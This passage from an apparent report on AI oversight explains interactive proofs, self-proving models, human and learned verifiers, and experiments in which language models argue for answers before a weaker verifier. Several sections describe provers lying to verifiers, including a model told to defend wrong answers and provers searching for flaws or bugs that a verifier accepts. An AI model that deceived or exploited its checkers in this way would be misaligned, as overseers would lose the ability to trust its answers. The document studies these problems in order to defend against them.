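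If developers cannot name the groups, they can train on the worst fraction of cases. A 5% limit on the average error over the worst 1% of questions also applies to every group that makes up 1% of questions. This limit is very strict, because a policy that is always right or always wrong on each question could be wrong on at most 0.05% of all questions, or 5,000 of the 10 million.

All these methods require knowing which answers are false. In debate training, developers see payoffs, and a lie that the judge accepts earns a high payoff. Training that concentrates on the lowest payoffs would then put less weight on the questions where lies succeed. Developers can correct for this only in groups where they can independently check a sample of the answers.

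## Can a checker vouch for each answer it accepts?

A limit on the error rate in each group still allows lies on individual questions. Another approach is to check each answer before users see it and withhold any that fails. If the check hardly ever accepts a false answer, whatever the question, it protects users on each question even though training rewarded only average performance.

Interactive proofs are checks of this kind. A powerful but untrusted prover argues for an answer, and a weaker verifier questions the prover, then accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier looks for flaws itself, whereas debate relies on a second AI system to find them.

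### How a weak verifier can catch a strong prover

The verifier V is an efficient program, and L(x) is again the correct answer to question x. V must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover that, for every question x, convinces V of L(x) with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every prover, every question x and every false answer y, V accepts y with probability at most s.

As in doubly-efficient debate, these conditions do not depend on the question distribution μ, and soundness holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how V works.

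Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea with graphs in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs have different structures, and V cannot check this on its own.

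1. V secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, and relabels its points at random.
2. V shows the prover the relabelled graph and asks which of the two it came from.
3. V rejects the claim if the prover is wrong. Otherwise it repeats the test with a new coin flip.

If the two graphs differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one V chose. If their structures are the same, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Repetition works on every false claim here because V flips a new coin each time, whereas repeated debates can all miss the same flaw.

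### Models that prove their own answers

A trained model will rarely be as good as the honest prover in the definition, so *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) keeps soundness unchanged and relaxes completeness. It defines a model's verifiability as the probability, over questions drawn from μ, that the model gives an answer and convinces V of it, and calls a model with high verifiability self-proving.

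Verifiability is an average, but soundness still holds for each question. For every x,

Pr[A(x) is false and V accepts it] ≤ s.

If a withheld answer doesn't count as false, the model and V together satisfy per-question honesty with δ = s, however badly training went. Poor training can reduce the number of answers the model proves, but it cannot raise the limit on false answers that V accepts.

Suppose code review had a sound verifier, and a policy always gave the wrong verdict on the payment library. The verifier would reject nearly all of those verdicts, so the engineers would usually get no verdict instead of a wrong one, and they could ask a person. The average-case part of the guarantee would then concern how useful the system is, not whether the answers it delivers are true.

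Amit and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of multipliers. To prove that the answer for 42 and 30 is 6, for example, the model can give −2 and 3, because −2 × 42 + 3 × 30 = 6. V can check that this sum is correct and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 42 and 30 must also divide the sum, so none is larger than 6. No false answer has a valid proof, so s is zero.

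The researchers trained models in several ways and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers. The first row below shows a model that learned only to give answers. The models in the other rows also learned from examples of accepted proofs.

| Training | Proved | Correct but not proved | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | None | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Accepted proofs | 60.3% | 38.5% | 1.2% |
| Accepted proofs, then reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 20.6% | 1.1% |
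| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 96.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

(For the reinforcement learning, the paper's text gives slightly different figures, a rise from 40% to 79.3%.)

The model in the first row is the most accurate, but its users cannot tell which 0.2% of answers are false. Users of the model in the last row who accept only proved answers never accept a false one, but they go without an answer 4% of the time. They should not fall back on the unproved answers, because about 35% of those are false.

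Refusals, like errors, can concentrate on one kind of question. If that kind becomes more common in use, refusals will rise, but the limit on accepted false answers will stay the same.

Reinforcement learning was also slow, taking four million iterations, because the model learns only from attempts that V accepts. A model that almost never produces a valid proof learns almost nothing, so Amit and colleagues first train it on accepted examples.

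### How much an acceptance tells the user

Soundness limits the chance that V accepts a given false answer, but users want to know the chance that an answer V has accepted is false. That chance also depends on how many of the submitted answers are false, as in the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 designs.

If s is 1% and V accepts every true answer, but 99.9% of the model's answers are false, then about 91% of the answers V accepts are false. The model could give this many false answers if the questions were far too hard for it, or if it were trying to deceive its users.

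Retries cause a similar problem, because a model can keep submitting false answers until V accepts one, like the attacker described earlier who keeps asking questions.

Making s very small solves both problems and often takes little computation. With 23 rounds of the graph protocol, s is about one in 8 million. Even if 99.9% of the submitted answers were false, only about 0.01% of the accepted answers would be false.

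### When the answer depends on human judgement

Classical interactive proofs require a problem with a complete mathematical definition, but many questions in oversight depend on human judgement, which no verifier can calculate. Theorists treat this judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. *How to Avoid Debate* constructs single-prover proofs for some computations that consult an oracle. The prover needs only moderate computing power, and the verifier consults the oracle far less often than the full computation would.

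A checker that looks at only a few human judgements cannot vouch for each answer it accepts in every kind of computation, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025. If the result depends on every one of a million judgements, the checker will probably miss a single false one. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore covers two special cases.

In the first, the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers cannot change the result. Suppose a prover claims that most of 1,000 studies support a conclusion, when people would judge that only a third do. The prover must misreport more than a sixth of the studies. If V picks 17 at random and asks people about them, it has at least a 95% chance of finding a false report, and 17 checks would also be enough for a million studies.

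The full protocols must also handle questions that depend on earlier answers, since the prover might change its record after learning which entries V wants to inspect. To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of the record at the start and later has to show that its answers match it.

In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that a few of its values reveal a lot about the others. V then needs only one query. The method can handle any database, because a standard technique converts it into such a formula. Human judgement doesn't come with such a formula, so the robust case matters more for oversight.

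*How to Avoid Debate* defines soundness in the usual way, as a high probability of rejecting any false statement, without averaging over questions. Some of its protocols achieve this against provers with unlimited computing power, but others, including the one for low-degree oracles, do so only against provers with limited computing power. In the robust case, the guarantee also requires that the particular computation be robust. If the 1,000 studies split almost evenly, a few changed judgements could reverse the result, so the guarantee would not apply.

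Robustness offers some protection against imperfect judges, because the result is still right if people misjudge a few studies but the majority is clear. But, as in the debate theorems, people's judgments count as correct, so a bias they share can lead V to accept a false conclusion.

Many important claims are not robust. One motivating example in *How to Avoid Debate* is a long legal contract, where a single bad passage falsifies the claim that every passage is right. The paper suggests adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But simple redundancy doesn't help much here. With 10,000 passages and five people judging each, a prover could hide one bad passage by misreporting three of the 50,000 judgements. V would need about 50,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one of those three.

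### When a person carries out the checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a language model directly and may make mistakes while checking its replies. In its example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap, and checks a random sample of them.

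Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs each check correctly with probability at least h. The false claim then passes the check with probability at most

1 − h(1 − q).

The organiser starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this number after each pass. A failed check ends the review with a rejection, and the organiser accepts the schedule if the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with $1 in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the organiser has at most a 5% chance of accepting the false claim. This holds for every false claim and every strategy the language model might use.

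The number of checks needed depends on what share of the possible checks would expose a false claim. If a schedule has 100 requirements and only one conflict, a random check finds it 1% of the time. With h = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passes to reach 20. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, on the same assumption, would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time.

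Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) suits the method better. A quick random test exposes any wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who runs five such tests would accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. If the person spent the same effort on one full multiplication, they would accept a wrong result at most 6.2% of the time and a right one at least 93.8% of the time. These figures are based on assumed human error rates, which nobody has yet measured for such checks.

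Measuring them would be difficult, because h must hold in every situation the model can create. A model could arrange accurate replies so that people misread them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is not evidence for such a bound. If developers have only that average, they have only an average-case guarantee.

### Verifiers that learn

When nobody can write a suitable verifier by hand, developers could train one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses neural networks for both the prover and the verifier. The verifier learns from labelled examples, such as programs that do or do not meet their specifications. The paper distinguishes a verifier with low expected loss, which is usually right on new examples, from one with low worst-case loss, which is hard to fool on any program. Hammond and Adam-Day would prefer the second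 for safety-critical systems. But a verifier that does well on every labelled example may still fail on others.

Training the two networks against each other does not guarantee that the verifier is sound. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in an earlier game, where the prover sends a single message, strategies can be in equilibrium without forming a valid proof system, and vice versa. They propose new games to avoid this problem.

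*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an intermediate goal, a "trustable" verifier. For most problems drawn from a distribution, this verifier accepts no false arguments, though it may reject some correct ones.

| Verifier | Problems covered | Arguments covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program with proven soundness | All | All |
| Trustable learned verifier | Most of those drawn from a distribution | All |
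| Learned verifier with low expected loss | Most of those drawn from a distribution | Most of those its prover gives |

The difference between the last two rows matters because a prover with its own copy of a learned verifier can search for false arguments that the verifier accepts, much as an attacker can search for questions that a policy answers falsely. A trustable verifier prevents this on most problems, but a prover could still fool it on every problem in a small group.

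### Language models as verifiers

Existing language models can play both roles without special training, but there is no proof of soundness. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) had one model answer multiple-choice questions and support each answer with three to five claims that could be checked separately. A second model could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. An answer counted as accepted only if the first model never changed it.

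Their main test paired Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They report that the verifier accepted answers to 77% of the questions and that 84.2% of those answers were correct. Zhang and colleagues, using run records from the same project, report 55% accepted and 93.5% of those correct for the same two models. They also report results for other pairs and for 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark.

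| Benchmark, prover and verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Accuracy if accepted | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 15% | 22% |
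| Humanity's Last Exam: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 59% | 31% |

On the harder benchmark, Haiku's acceptance did not indicate that Sonnet's answer was right. The accepted answers were slightly less accurate than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. The stronger pair did much better, but 41% of the answers its checker accepted were false.

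High accuracy among accepted answers doesn't show that a verifier is good at catching errors. With the Gemini pair on GPQA, 97.3% of accepted answers were correct, mainly because the prover was seldom wrong. The verifier accepted three of the prover's eight false answers, too small a sample for a reliable rate.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the correct GPQA answers and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, though the difference could be due to chance. These rates cover only two ways of lying, and soundness would have to cover all of them. A prover trained against Haiku might find much more effective lies.

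### Language models as provers

Shu and colleagues tested the other role with Merlin-Bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an AI agent must convince a verifier program that a claim is true. The agent submits a single piece of evidence in 36 tasks and converses with the verifier over several rounds in another 40. The remaining 24 use existing tools for checking proofs and programs. In each task, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most about one in 8 million.

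Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 62 tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra about 41. On the 40 conversational tasks, Sol averaged 21 and Terra about 9. Every claim in the benchmark is true, so each failure is a case where the verifier would withhold a true answer. The results therefore measure how useful such agents would be as provers but don't test whether they could deceive a verifier.

Some failures had little to do with finding a proof. Among failed runs on the conversational tasks, 44% of Sol's and 58% of Terra's involved practical errors, such as mistakes in following the protocol or using tools. Better instructions and tools might prevent many of these. The rates also don't apply directly to ordinary questions, because Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that Sol could complete with hints and that at least one weaker model failed.

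### What the guarantee costs

A sound verifier can guarantee only the written claim. If a specification requires only that a payment program never overdraw an account, a program that refuses every payment meets it, and a verifier would be right to accept the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) develops ways for language models to produce verified code, but acknowledges that it does not close the gap between written specifications and verified code.

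The verifier must also run as intended. A limit of one in 8 million accounts for unlucky coin flips but not for bugs in the verifier. Training makes these bugs more dangerous because it rewards every answer the verifier accepts, including any that exploit a bug. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore adds an audit of the submitted code, and the audit can overrule the verifier.

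Someone also has to deal with the withheld answers. A company that sends them to human reviewers keeps the guarantee for the accepted answers, but has to pay for the reviews. The reviewers will also mainly see questions whose answers the AI system found hardest to prove, and people may find those questions hardest too.

### Which oversight questions qualify

| Question | Could a sound verifier check the answer? |
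|---|---|
| Does this program meet this formal specification? | Yes, if the model can find a proof |
| Is this calculation right? | Yes, and often much faster than repeating it |
| Do most of these studies support the conclusion? | Yes, if the majority is clear and people judge the studies well |
| Is every passage of this contract acceptable? | Only by having people check nearly every passage |
| Does this code contain sabotage? | Only for kinds of sabotage that a specification rules out |
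| Is this a promising research direction? | No, because there is no agreed definition of a correct answer |

Checking each answer works best for questions with exact definitions, which are often only part of what developers need to know. For example, developers might ask the agent in the debate safety case sketch how a piece of software should decide what to cache. The agent could prove that its code always returns the same data as the software would without a cache, but not that the design will suit next year's users. For that part of the answer, developers would still depend on the agent's honesty and their own judgement.
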